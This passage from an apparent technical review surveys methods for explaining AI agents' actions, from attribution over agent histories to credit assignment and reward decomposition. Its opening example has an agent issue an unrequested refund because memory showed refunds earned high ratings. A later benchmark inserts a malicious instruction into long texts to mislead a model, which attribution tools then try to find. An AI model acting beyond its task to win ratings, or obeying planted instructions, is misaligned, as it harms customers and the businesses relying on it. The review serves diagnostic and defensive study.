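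These percentages correspond to about 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes. The paper's summary of the runs instead gives 22 failures and 28 successes, and doesn't explain the difference. Fisher's exact test on the counts implied by the percentages gives a p-value of about 0.03. That would be weak evidence for a single comparison, and it's weaker here because the study looked at six requirements on this benchmark alone.

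The result also didn't recur on AssistantBench, where the judge found inconsistent state tracking in 45 per cent of failures and one of the two successes. Two successful runs are too few to settle much. Poor tool choice appeared in 48 per cent of failures and neither success, so the paper reports an infinite ratio. But even if successful runs had this error as often as failed ones, there would be about a 27 per cent chance that neither of the two had it.

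Chaduvula and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict success on the airline tasks from the judge's six labels, and applied SHAP to it. Intent alignment had the highest average score (0.47), followed by state tracking (0.42) and correct tool use (0.42). These averages don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the predicted chance of success, and the judge had marked incorrect tool use more often in successful runs than in failed ones. An engineer who worked on tool errors because of the high score could easily be wasting effort.

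SHAP could not have found the step where a run failed, because its input was six yes-or-no labels for the whole run. Chaduvula and colleagues never applied it to the agent's choices. Their experiment shows, unsurprisingly, that a summary of a run doesn't reveal where it went wrong. Whether attribution on individual steps would have helped remains open.

### Attributing an agent's action to its history

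Several studies from 2026 apply attribution to the agent's choices. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) begins with a customer who asks about a delayed parcel and an agent that immediately issues a refund, though nothing in the request calls for one. The paper's method traces the refund to the agent's memory, which recorded that earlier refunds had earned high ratings.

The method divides a run into components $C_1, C_2, \ldots$, such as a message, a memory or a tool result, and shows them to the model in order. After each one, it measures the log-probability of the action $a$ that the agent eventually took. The component's score is the increase it brings:

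$$g_i = \log \pi(a \mid C_1, \ldots, C_i) - \log \pi(a \mid C_1, \ldots, C_{i-1}).$$

The method then scores individual sentences within the highest-scoring components. Each score reflects how much the action's probability falls when the sentence is missing and how much the sentence supports the action on its own.

A Shapley value would average over every order in which the components could appear, whereas this score uses only the actual order. That helps in the example of the document and the note, because the document came first and so gets nearly all the credit, in line with its full effect. The score works less well when a component matters only in combination with a later one. For example, a rule about late deliveries may do little to make a refund likely until the customer mentions that a parcel is late, and the customer's message would then get the credit for both.

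Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight runs they constructed. In 94 per cent of cases, the top-ranked sentence was one that all five human annotators had marked as a likely cause, compared with 81 per cent for leave-one-out. This is encouraging, but eight runs is a small sample, and the annotators judged which sentences looked influential. Agreement with them therefore measures how plausible an explanation is rather than how faithful it is.

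In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested both simple methods on a much larger set of 1,351 runs, in which a language model helped to label the main cause of an action. Neither method worked well for every kind of action. Scoring components in chronological order identified the labelled cause for 34 per cent of unsafe actions and 15 per cent of refusals to do something unsafe, while leave-one-out identified it for 54 and 70 per cent. The chronological method did better on ordinary actions in line with the user's task, at 62 per cent against 37.

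Finding the cause is harder when it is further from the action. For unsafe actions, leave-one-out found the labelled cause 85 per cent of the time when it came immediately before the action, but only 37 per cent when anything came between them. For refusals, the figures were 95 and 45 per cent. Part of the drop may come from having more candidates to choose between. The average distance in these runs was under four components and the longest was 23, whereas the refund agent's mistake lies 35 steps before the payment.

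Another problem is that a single action can involve several decisions. An agent that refunds a customer €10 has decided to issue a refund, how much to pay and which order to refund, and each decision may have a different source. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the analyst specify a question, such as which policy justified the action or where a value came from.

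The method gives a small language model the history and two options: the action the agent took, and an alternative without the part in question. For the refund, the alternative might be to proceed without committing to €10. It then calculates how sensitive the model's preference is to each word in the history, giving extra weight to words related to the question. The method doesn't need access to the agent's own model, which is useful because many agents run on models that outsiders can reach only through an online service.

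Liu and colleagues combined three such small models, used a fourth to settle some disagreements, and found the correct source for 64.5 per cent of 1,041 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read the same runs and answered directly, was correct for 60.4 per cent. The small models were better than Claude at identifying the relevant policy (86 per cent against 54) but worse at finding the source of a particular value, such as an address or an order number (37 per cent against 68).

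In almost three quarters of their errors on such values, the method picked a later mention of the information instead of its first appearance. In one run, a customer-service agent found a ZIP code in a tool result at step 12, used it at step 17, and used it again in the action under study. The method chose step 17. With the refund agent, this kind of error would direct the analyst to the note at step 20 instead of the outdated document.

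Liu and colleagues also compared the small models with the model that had produced some of the runs. Several models that were worse at reproducing the agent's actions were better at finding the labelled sources. This makes sense if the task is to find text that supports an action, which any competent reader can do. A high score on this benchmark therefore doesn't establish what influenced the agent, and Liu and colleagues say that their results describe evidence in the visible history, not causes inside the model.

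### How the cost grows with the length of the history

Methods that delete or rearrange text must rerun the model for each change, and each run processes much of the history. If the history has $n$ pieces of $L$ tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), leave-one-out needs $n$ runs of $(n-1)L$ tokens, or roughly $n^2L$ tokens. Estimating Shapley values from $e$ random orders takes a number of tokens proportional to $e\,n^2L$. Doubling the number of pieces therefore quadruples the number of tokens processed.

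*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reduces this by searching in groups. It divides the text into a few large groups, scores each one, discards the least important and splits each remaining group in half, repeating until it finds the $K$ most important pieces. The number of tokens then grows in proportion to $K\,e\,n\,L$, so if $K$ stays the same, doubling the history only doubles the work.

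They tested several methods on stories averaging about 18,000 words, into which they had inserted the same malicious instruction five times. Each method had to find the passages that made the model give a false answer:

| Method | Seconds per answer | Share of selected passages that were malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Each passage on its own | 5 | 0.95 |
| Gradients | 11 | 0.05 |
| Leave-one-out | 464 | 0.21 |
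| ContextCite (a version of LIME) | 648 | 0.78 |
| Shapley values from 5 random orders | 1,043 | 0.71 |
| TracLLM | 645 | 0.96 |

Leave-one-out did badly because, as in the refund example, deleting one copy of the instruction makes little difference when four others remain. Testing each passage on its own did well because one copy was enough to mislead the model. This method would be less useful if the answer depended on two passages together, such as one stating that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie.

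Attention weights offer a faster way to search. A language model calculates these numbers as it reads, and they determine how much each token draws on the others. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) averages the largest attention weights in each passage over several random selections of the passages. This takes about 10 seconds per answer, compared with more than 100 for TracLLM, and was more accurate in the paper's tests.

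All these times are for explaining a single output. Explaining every step of an agent's run takes far more computation, because the history grows as the agent works. If each step adds 500 tokens and an analyst applies leave-one-out to every action, the model must process about 10 million tokens for a run of 40 steps and about 10.6 billion for a run of 400 steps, roughly a thousand times as many for a run ten times as long.

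Gradient methods avoid most of the repeated runs because one backward pass scores the entire history. In tests by Liu and colleagues, gradient methods took 2 to 3 seconds per question, while methods that deleted or gradually revealed text took 6 to 16 seconds on the same small models. But computing gradients requires keeping a lot of intermediate data in memory. When Qian and colleagues tried a gradient method with a 70-billion-parameter model, it ran out of memory on the long cases.

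## How can a late outcome be traced back to an early action?

Feature attribution connects an action to the text that came before it. To find out why the refund was wrong, the retailer also needs to connect the result at step 40 to the actions that led to it. Reinforcement learning researchers call this problem credit assignment, and they have worked on it for decades because an agent that learns from rewards must work out which of its actions to repeat. Most of their methods were therefore designed for training agents, though a few are meant to explain them.

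### A key worth 10 points

In an example game, an agent can pick up a key at step 1 or leave it behind. At step 100 it reaches a door, which gives a reward of 10 if the agent has the key and nothing if it doesn't. At each of the 98 steps in between, the game adds or takes away 1 point at random, whatever the agent does. Under its policy, the agent takes the key half the time.

The random rewards average zero, so the expected return is 10 with the key and 0 without it, and the value before the choice is 5. Taking the key therefore has an advantage of 10 − 5 = +5, and leaving it has an advantage of −5. But with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that arrives 99 steps later is multiplied by $0.99^{99} \approx 0.37$, so the door's reward is worth only 3.7 at step 1 and the advantage of taking the key shrinks to about 1.85.

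The agent doesn't know these averages and has to estimate them from its runs. The total of the 98 random rewards has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{98} \approx 9.9$, about as large as the effect of the key. If an analyst picks one run with the key and one without, the run without the key has the higher return more than 20 per cent of the time. Discounting makes this worse because it cuts the reward at the door to 37 per cent of its size but the standard deviation only to 66 per cent, as the random rewards come earlier. Estimating the key's value with the same relative precision then takes about three times as many runs.

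Many other actions could have caused a high return. Suppose the agent turns left or right at each of the 98 steps, with no effect on its rewards. An analyst who compares the average returns after left and right turns at each step, and flags any difference of more than two standard errors, will flag four or five of these steps by chance, on average.

The simplest training methods, called Monte Carlo methods, credit each action with all the rewards that follow it. This is correct on average but needs many runs to overcome the noise. Temporal-difference methods keep an estimate of the return at every step and adjust each estimate towards the next one. In the most basic version, the reward at the door moves back one step per run, so it reaches the key only after the agent has opened the door about a hundred times. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proved that the number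 of updates needed to correct the estimates can grow exponentially with the delay. A common compromise between the two approaches gives recent actions more credit. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) objects that this uses time as a stand-in for relevance. In the key game, a pointless turn at step 99 would get more credit than picking up the key.

### Rewarding changes in the prediction

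RUDDER turns credit assignment into a prediction problem. It collects finished runs and trains a recurrent neural network, which reads a run step by step and keeps a memory of it, to predict the return of the whole run at every step. If $g_t$ is the prediction after step $t$, the new reward for that step is

$$\tilde r_t = g_t - g_{t-1}.$$

The changes in the prediction from one step to the next add up to the difference between the last prediction and the first. A correction at the end covers any remaining error, so each run's total reward and the best policy stay the same.

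In the key game, an accurate network starts with a prediction of 5 and raises it to 10 when the agent takes the key. Each random reward then moves the prediction by 1. Opening the door doesn't change the prediction, which already accounts for it. The agent therefore gets +5 at step 1, when it made the choice, and nothing at step 100. For the refund agent, using the probabilities from the first section, the prediction would fall from 0.70 to 0.10 when the agent opened the old document and from 0.10 to 0 when it paid. An analyst would see most of the drop at step 5, provided the network had learned to recognise the old document.

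A network trained to predict returns could easily miss the early cause. By step 99 the agent is holding the key, and the network could base its prediction on that while ignoring how the key got there. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". They address it by giving the network the changes between successive states, in which the key shows up only when the agent picks it up. The refund agent has the same problem, since its note at step 20 predicts the wrong payment just as well as the document does.

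Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to a standard training method on 52 Atari games. With RUDDER, the method learned faster on 32 games and reached a higher final score on 29. A fair coin flipped 52 times would split at least as unevenly as 29 to 23 about half the time, so the final scores are weak evidence of a general benefit. The improvement was clearest in games with long delays, where RUDDER should help. In Bowling, for example, the points come at the end of the episode, and RUDDER moved them to the actions that steered the ball into the pins.

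The prediction can also change for reasons other than the agent's actions. The random rewards change it too, and RUDDER assigns each one to the step at which it arrives. A refund agent's chance of success, for example, might fall because a customer gave the wrong order number. Finding the agent's own contribution requires comparing its action with the others it could have taken.

### Reasoning back from the outcome

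Hindsight credit assignment makes this comparison by starting from the outcome. Let $h(a \mid s, u)$ be the probability that the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, given that the run later reached outcome $u$. Dividing this by the policy's own probability for the action gives, by Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{h(a \mid s, u)}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(u \mid s, a)}{P(u \mid s)}.$$

The ratio shows how much more likely the action made the outcome. In the key game, the agent takes the key in half of all runs but in every run where it opens the door, so the ratio is 1/0.5 = 2. A turn at step 50 has a ratio of 1, because the agent is as likely to turn that way in runs where it opens the door as in runs overall. The refund agent opens the old document in 25 per cent of all runs and 75 per cent of those that end with a wrong refund. The ratio is 3, so opening the old document makes a wrong refund three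 times as likely as it is on average.

To calculate an advantage, Harutyunyan and colleagues multiply each later reward by the ratio minus 1 and average over runs. The agent opens the door in half the runs, so the key's advantage is 0.5 × (2 − 1) × 10 = 5, as before. Leaving the key has a ratio of 0, so the same runs give it an advantage of 0.5 × (0 − 1) × 10 = −5. Monte Carlo methods, by contrast, can learn about an action only from runs that contain it.

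A reward with a ratio of 1 drops out of the calculation, which should reduce noise. In the key game, the random rewards drop out when each is treated as its own outcome, because a random reward carries no information about the key. But the main version of the method treats the complete later state as the outcome, and that state includes the key in the agent's hand. The ratio is then 2 in runs with the key and 0 in runs without it, so all 98 random rewards stay in the calculation.

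Another version uses the return as the outcome and credits an action with a share $1 - \pi/h$ of it. Suppose the agent takes the key and finishes with 10 points. Runs without the key also reach 10 points fairly often through luck, so $h$ is only about 0.62, and taking the key is credited with about 20 per cent of the return, or 2 points.

The agent doesn't know the probabilities $h$ in advance, so it has to learn them by training a classifier to guess its past actions from what happened later. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues, 2021) lists learning them efficiently from limited data as an open problem. Errors in the learned $h$ cause errors in the credit, particularly for rare actions, because dividing by a small $\pi$ makes the errors larger.

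### Separating skill from luck

An agent can make a poor choice and still do well because the rest of the run went its way. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tried to remove this luck from the credit. In their version of the key game, the agent collects 10 apples on its way to the door. In some runs each apple is worth 10 points and in others 1 point, while the door is always worth 1. An agent that collects every apple but never takes the key earns 100 or 10, for an average of 55. The table shows the credit for its choice at the start, first measured against that average and then against what the apples were worth in the same run:

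| Choice | Compared with | Apples worth 10 | Apples worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the key | Average return (55) | 46 | −44 |
| Leaves the key | Average return (55) | 45 | −45 |
| Takes the key | Return from the apples (100 or 10) | 1 | 1 |
| Leaves the key | Return from the apples (100 or 10) | 0 | 0 |

An agent doesn't know beforehand which parts of a run were luck, so the method has to learn this. One network reads the whole run and condenses it into a summary, $\Phi_t$. Training rewards the summary for helping to predict the return, but penalises it if a classifier can use it to work out which action the agent took at step $t$. The credit is the difference between the actual return and the return expected in light of the summary:

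$$G_t - v(s_t, \Phi_t).$$

In one run of the 10-point key game, the agent takes the key but the random rewards total −10. The return is 0, which is 5 below average, so taking the key looks like a mistake. But the expected return given random rewards of −10 is −5, so taking the key gets a credit of 0 − (−5) = +5. If the summary also showed that the agent had taken the key, the expected return would already include the door's 10 points, and taking the key would get no credit.

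When the apples varied in value, the counterfactual method learned to open the door quickly and consistently, while a standard method needed around three billion steps to open it 80 per cent of the time. Both versions of hindsight credit assignment did worse than the counterfactual method, and they also did poorly when every apple was worth 1, a task that the standard method solved. In a separate test with very little noise, the counterfactual method fell behind because its summary still contained some information about the action, so the method attributed some of the agent's own effect to chance.

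Mesnard and colleagues point out that an ordinary value estimate describes what would happen on average if the agent took an action, while a counterfactual describes what would have happened in a particular run. Calculating a counterfactual means inferring the chance events of that run, changing the action, and working out the result with the same chance events. This normally requires a causal model of the environment, and two models can fit the same data yet give different counterfactuals. The summary avoids needing a full model by keeping only information that doesn't depend on the action. It also treats the agent's later choices as chance, so an evaluation of step 5 would count the refund agent's later failure to check the document as bad luck.

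### Good on average, harmful in this run

Credit used for training is an average over possible runs, because the agent will face new cases and should learn to do what usually works. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) notes that a training method often has only one run to work from, but should ideally account for other ways that run could have gone by chance. A customer with a complaint, however, wants an explanation of the run that happened.

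The two can point in opposite directions. Suppose the refund agent can check the courier's records for the delivery date or rely on the customer's word, and does each half the time. The records are right in 90 per cent of cases. If they are right, checking leads to the right refund, and if they are wrong, it leads to the wrong one. Relying on the customer gives the right refund 60 per cent of the time. In this run, the agent checks, the record is wrong, and so is the refund. The choice to check can then receive any of these scores:

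| What the score takes as given | Score for checking |
|---|---|
| Only the situation before the choice (advantage) | 0.90 − 0.75 = +0.15 |
| The refund was wrong (hindsight ratio) | 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.4 |
| The history contained a wrong record (hindsight ratio) | 1 / 0.5 = 2 |
| The courier's record was wrong, whether or not the agent looked (counterfactual) | 0 − 0.30 = −0.30 |

All four are correct. The ratio of 0.4 means checking makes wrong refunds less common, and the ratio of 2 means checking is how a wrong record gets into the history. The counterfactual score is negative because, with this faulty record, relying on the customer would have worked 60 per cent of the time and checking never would. For runs with an accurate record, the same calculation gives +0.20. The average over all runs is +0.15, so training the agent to stop checking because of this complaint would make it worse.

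*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes each hindsight method by its context, its outcome and the resulting credit, which makes the choice of outcome explicit. Explanations should also state which outcome they use, because changing it from "wrong refund" to "wrong record in the history" reverses the apparent effect of checking.

The counterfactual score best matches what the customer wants to know, but it is the hardest to get. A transcript shows the courier's record only if the agent looked it up, so a summary containing the record would reveal the agent's action, which the method forbids. The analyst would have to learn about the error independently, perhaps from a later correction by the courier, or rerun the agent from that step.

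### Finding the critical steps

Two methods use similar ideas to explain agents that have finished training. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) fits a model that predicts a game's final reward from its sequence of states and actions, without needing access to the agent's network. A recurrent network first encodes each step, and a Gaussian process then captures how steps resemble one another, both within a game and across games. The last stage is a linear regression with one weight per step, and the size of each weight indicates how important that step is.

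In the basic version, the weights are the same for every game, so they show which points in a game tend to matter. To explain a particular game, Guo and colleagues add the steps that correlate most with those points. This method works well for short games that begin in much the same way, but less well for the refund agent, because the policy search might come at step 5 in one run and step 15 in another.

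One way to test an explanation is to replay a game up to the start of the longest stretch the explanation marks as critical, make the agent act randomly during that stretch, and then let it finish normally. A good explanation should pick out a short stretch where random actions change the result a lot. EDGE did better on this test than RUDDER and several attribution methods. In a related test on Pong, a simple table-tennis video game, random actions at 30 steps that EDGE identified as critical lowered the agent's win rate by 65 percentage points, compared with 20 to 30 points for steps chosen with the other methods. In two other games, You-Shall-Not-Pass (a runner against a blocker) and Kick-And-Defend, EDGE's lead over the next best method was only about 1 to 2 points.

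StateMask, by Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), finds critical steps by replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones. A second network, the mask, uses the state of the game to select which actions to replace. It is trained to keep the average reward as close as possible to the original, with a bonus for every action it replaces, so the steps it leaves alone are the ones where a random action would lower the reward. In Pong, the mask replaces actions while the ball is flying away from the agent and stops as the ball comes back. Across 10 games, the masked agents' average reward differed from the original by 5 per cent on average and 15 per cent at most.

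Cheng and colleagues compared the two methods in several games. They used the critical steps to attack the agent with random actions, and also to repair it by giving it extra training from those points. The changes in win rate, in percentage points, were:

| Game | Attack: EDGE | Attack: StateMask | Repair: EDGE | Repair: StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −63.0 | −84.9 | +1.1 | +1.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −2.6 | −35.9 | +0.1 | +2.4 |
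| Connect 4 | −33.3 | −35.4 | +2.0 | +2.4 |
| DouDizhu (a card game) | −0.3 | −29.9 | 0.0 | +0.5 |

StateMask did better throughout, but the figures depend heavily on the set-up. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, the agent lost 35 points under the EDGE-based attack in Guo and colleagues' tests, but under 3 points in the StateMask tests, which attacked a different number of steps. Neither paper's main comparison includes an attack on randomly chosen steps, which would show how much of the damage occurs regardless of which steps are attacked.

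The repairs improved performance much less than the attacks reduced it. Some agents had little room to improve. Knowing where a random action would hurt also doesn't show which action would be better. One of EDGE's results is more encouraging. A runner kept losing to an opponent that deliberately fell over to confuse it. When Guo and colleagues hid the opponent from the runner at the steps EDGE identified as critical, the runner's win rate rose by 35 points, compared with 9 to 25 points when other methods chose the steps. Here the explanation led to a specific hypothesis about why the runner lost, and the intervention supported it.

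StateMask can miss the most important choice in a run. The agent in the key game takes the key half the time. If the mask reversed its choice at step 1, the agent would still have the key half the time and earn 5 on average, so the mask could intervene there without lowering the average reward. StateMask would therefore rate step 1 as unimportant, even though it decides whether the door opens. If the agent always took the key, StateMask would rate the same step as important. The method finds the steps where the agent's policy is better than chance, which may not be the steps that decided the run. Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that it may overlook steps whose good and bad effects cancel out.

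It's also unclear what a random action would be for a language-model agent. A random string of words would ruin almost any step, so nearly every step would look critical. An analyst could instead choose randomly among reasonable tool calls, but the scores would depend on which calls the analyst considered reasonable.

### Credit for language-model agents

Training methods for language-model agents often start with no credit for individual steps. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares the results. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes how this works for long tasks, where each run receives a single reward. If a correct refund earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and six of eight runs are correct, the average reward is 0.75 and each wrong run falls 0.75 below it. In a wrong run with 40 actions, every action then gets the same negative credit, including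 the sensible ones.

The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) counts 56 methods that try to be more precise, along with 13 that support them. Some build on the methods above. For example, SPA-RL follows RUDDER in spreading the final reward over the steps according to estimated progress, and HCAPO adapts hindsight credit assignment. The methods also differ in what they give credit to, from single tokens to whole responses. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates values for both tokens and responses and combines them, since a good response can contain a bad choice.

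Most of this work aims to train better agents, but Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, use credit to assess finished runs. Their score, the progress advantage, comes from comparing a model after reinforcement learning with the same model before it. The earlier version is called the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. This kind of training usually seeks high rewards while keeping the model close to the reference, so in each situation the ideal policy maximises

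$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[q^*(s,a) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}\right],$$

where $q^*$ is the expected return after action $a$ and $\beta$ sets the cost of moving away from the reference. The solution multiplies each reference probability by a factor that is larger for better actions:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(q^*(s,a) - v^*(s))/\beta}.$$

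Here $v^*$ is the highest value that the sum can reach. Taking logarithms gives

$$q^*(s,a) - v^*(s) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}.$$

The left side is an advantage, although $v^*$ includes the penalty for diverging from the reference model and so differs slightly from an ordinary value. The right side requires only the probabilities the two models give to the action. An action's score is positive if training made it more likely and negative if less likely.

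Suppose the refund agent's reference model opened the current document half the time and the trained model does so three quarters of the time. With $\beta = 1$, opening the current document scores log(0.75/0.5) = 0.41 and opening the old one scores log(0.25/0.5) = −0.69. These scores correctly favor the current document, but only because training taught the agent to prefer it. If the training tasks had never included outdated documents, training might have raised the probability of opening the first search result from 0.5 to 0.9. Opening the old document would then score log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 whenever it came first, because the method gives a positive score to any action that training made more likely, even a mistake.

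Oh and colleagues tested failure location on Who & When, a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, with the decisive step labeled in each run. Picking the step with the lowest score in each run approached the accuracy of AgenTracer, a model trained for the task, and came closest on runs from hand-designed agent teams. The task was difficult for all the methods, including AgenTracer.

The progress advantage also helps to predict whether a run succeeded. On 50 airline tasks from a successor to τ-bench, successful runs scored higher than failed ones 72 to 87 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, judging the same runs, reached 52 to 73 per cent. On 114 retail tasks, the progress advantage reached 66 to 72 per cent, and Claude did better for three of the four models, with 85 to 90 per cent. Neither approach is clearly better. Ranking whole runs is also easier than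 finding the step where a run went wrong.

The derivation assumes that training reached the ideal policy and that the analyst has the true reference model, which is the version from just before reinforcement learning. Developers rarely publish that version, so Oh and colleagues mostly used an earlier base model. To test how much this matters, they trained their own small model on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and used the score to choose one of 128 attempts at each puzzle. The chosen attempt always succeeded when they computed the score with the true reference, but with the base model the success rate was only 4.1 points higher than for a random choice.

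In a repeat of the test on FrozenLake, where a move goes as intended only 80 per cent of the time, all the references gave similar improvements, but even the true one fell far short of picking a successful attempt every time. This is expected, because the formula averages over what the environment might do next. In the courier example, checking the records would score well however wrong the record turned out to be.

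### What the methods need, and how the cost grows

The progress advantage needs only one transcript because developers have already paid for the runs, during training. The other methods need many runs of their own:

| Method | Runs and rewards | Other requirements | Computation as a run gets longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUDDER | Many finished runs with their returns | A network that predicts returns | Grows in proportion to length |
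| Hindsight credit assignment, using later states | Many runs with rewards | A classifier that guesses past actions | Grows with the square of length |
| Counterfactual credit assignment | Many runs with rewards | A summary network, a value estimate and an action classifier | Grows in proportion to length, or its square with an attention network |
| EDGE | Many finished runs with final rewards | No access to the agent's network | Grows with the cube of length, unless the analyst uses an approximation |
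| StateMask | Many new runs with rewards | A simulator, and the ability to override actions | Grows in proportion to length for each run |
| Progress advantage | One transcript, no reward | Action probabilities from the trained and reference models | Both models read the transcript once |

The second row contains a square because the method compares each step with every later one. A run of 40 steps has 780 such pairs, and a run of 400 steps has 79,800. RUDDER avoids this, but its recurrent network works less well on very long sequences, so for the Atari games Arjona-Medina and colleagues split the runs into chunks of 500 frames. If the cause and the outcome fall in different chunks, the network can't easily connect them. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes successors that need less computation. One divides the return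 equally among all the steps, and another fits it using a random selection of steps, which loses some accuracy.

Longer tasks also need more runs. If the key game had ten times as many random rewards, the variance of the return would be about ten times as large, so an analyst would need ten times as many runs for the same precision. Each run would also be ten times as long, which makes a hundred times as many steps in total. For a language-model agent, each step is a call to the model, and many steps also involve a tool or a simulated customer.

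## Can an action be explained by what the agent expects to follow?

Credit assignment works back from a result to the actions that led to it, but people often explain their own actions by what they expected to follow. Someone who left home early, for example, will say it was to catch a train. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of everyday explanations refer to intentions, and argues for explaining agents in the same way. A fraud classifier doesn't need such explanations because it doesn't choose its output to bring about a later result, whereas reinforcement learning trains an agent to prefer actions with good long-term consequences. Saulières counts 16 works that explain an action by the states the agent expects to reach and 10 that use the rewards it expects to collect.

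### Splitting the reward into kinds

The value of an action, $q(s,a)$, is a single number that mixes everything the agent stands to gain or lose. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, split the reward into kinds that a person would recognise and train a separate value function $q_c$ for each kind $c$. The parts add up to the whole:

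$$q(s,a) = \sum_c q_c(s,a).$$

Suppose the refund agent earns 10 points for paying the right sum, loses a little for every step it takes, and pays for each tool call. It has just opened the outdated policy and can either carry on to the order or search for a newer version. Its learned values might be:

| Kind of reward | Carry on | Search for a newer version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9.0 | 9.1 | −0.1 |
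| Speed | −2.0 | −2.3 | +0.3 |
| Cost | −1.0 | −1.1 | +0.1 |
| Total | 6.0 | 5.7 | +0.3 |

The last column is what Juozapaitis and colleagues call a reward difference explanation. They also define a shorter version for tasks with too many kinds of reward to list readably, such as the video game Dota 2, which has more than ten. The short version contains the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages total 0.1, and the advantage in speed outweighs them on its own. The short version also lists just enough disadvantages to show why every advantage in the set is needed, which here is the loss of accuracy. The agent carried on because the time saved outweighed a slight loss of accuracy.

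The accuracy row suggests that the agent is misjudging accuracy rather than overvaluing speed. Given the probabilities from the first section, an agent that carries on with the old document pays the right sum only 10 per cent of the time, so the first entry should be 1.0. If a search would lead it to the current document, the second should be 9.0. The agent is giving up 8 points of accuracy to save 0.4 points of time and cost. Training tasks with outdated documents might correct the estimate, whereas changing the reward for speed would do little good.

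These values are useful only if they all describe the same future behaviour. An earlier method trained each value function as if its own kind of reward were the only one. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested it in a grid world with gold and a treasure chest, where reaching the treasure ends the run. The agent stayed beside the treasure, repeatedly walking into a wall. Its value for gold was based on fetching the gold next, and its value for treasure on taking the treasure next, so their sum was higher for walking into the wall than for taking the treasure. Inspecting the separate values revealed the problem.

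Their own method first finds the next action with the highest total value, then updates every $q_c$ assuming the agent will take that action. They proved that the separate values converge to the correct ones if the agent stores them in a table, but the proof doesn't cover neural networks. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues extended the idea to a broad class of algorithms that train a policy alongside its value estimates, and used it to diagnose agents during development.

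Someone has to divide the reward into kinds before training starts. Many language-model agents learn from a single score for success or failure, which leaves nothing to divide. A benchmark like CXBench, which scores the result and the process separately, would supply two kinds of reward. The differences also don't show which events the agent expects. We can't tell from an accuracy value of 9.0 whether the agent expected the document to be current or expected a colleague to catch the mistake.

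### Comparing two futures

A more direct approach is to simulate what would happen. In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018) let the user propose an alternative by asking, for example, "why did you go up and then right, instead of right until the wall and then up?" The method adds a bonus to the values of the actions the user suggested, just large enough for the agent to prefer them. The bonus fades with distance from the current state, so the agent soon returns to its usual behaviour. This makes the comparison more realistic than forcing the agent to follow the user's route to the end.

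The method then simulates the original and altered policies with a model of the environment's dynamics. Classifiers translate the simulated states into terms such as "next to a trap" or "in the forest", and the explanation lists the consequences that occur under one policy but not the other. For the refund agent, the explanation might be that searching for a newer policy delays the payment by three steps and leads to a refund of €20 instead of €10.

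That answer requires a model in which the search can find a newer document. If the model comes from training tasks where every policy had only one version, the simulated search will find nothing and will look like a waste of time in the explanation, which would then repeat the agent's mistake instead of exposing it.

Simulating only the most probable path, as van der Waa and colleagues suggest for random environments, can also hide likely failures. If each of ten steps has a 10 per cent chance of going wrong, the most probable path contains no errors, yet 65 per cent of runs contain at least one. As an alternative, the researchers mention building a full map of possible paths, which would show the failures but take longer to read.

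### Chains of cause and effect

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) explains an action by the chain of effects that leads from it to a reward. The paper's action influence model is a graph whose nodes are quantities in the environment. Its arrows show which quantities affect others, and each arrow is associated with an action. During training, a regression estimates the size of each effect from the agent's experience.

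The main example is a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine quantities. Building supply depots lets the agent have more units, which destroy more enemy units and buildings. To answer "why did you build a supply depot?", the method follows this chain to the reward and reports the beginning and the end. To answer "why not build barracks?", it works out when barracks would have been the better choice and compares those conditions with the actual ones. Barracks would have been better if the agent had three supply depots, but it has one, so the answer is that it needs more depots to destroy more of the enemy's forces.

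Madumal and colleagues tested the models by using them to predict the agent's next action. The simplest version was right 95 per cent of the time in StarCraft but only 57 per cent for a simulated two-legged robot, whose continuous movements the method can't represent well. Good predictions make a model more useful, but they don't show that the agent chose its actions because of these causal chains. The agents learned which actions led to reward without learning a causal model, and the researchers drew the model's arrows by hand.

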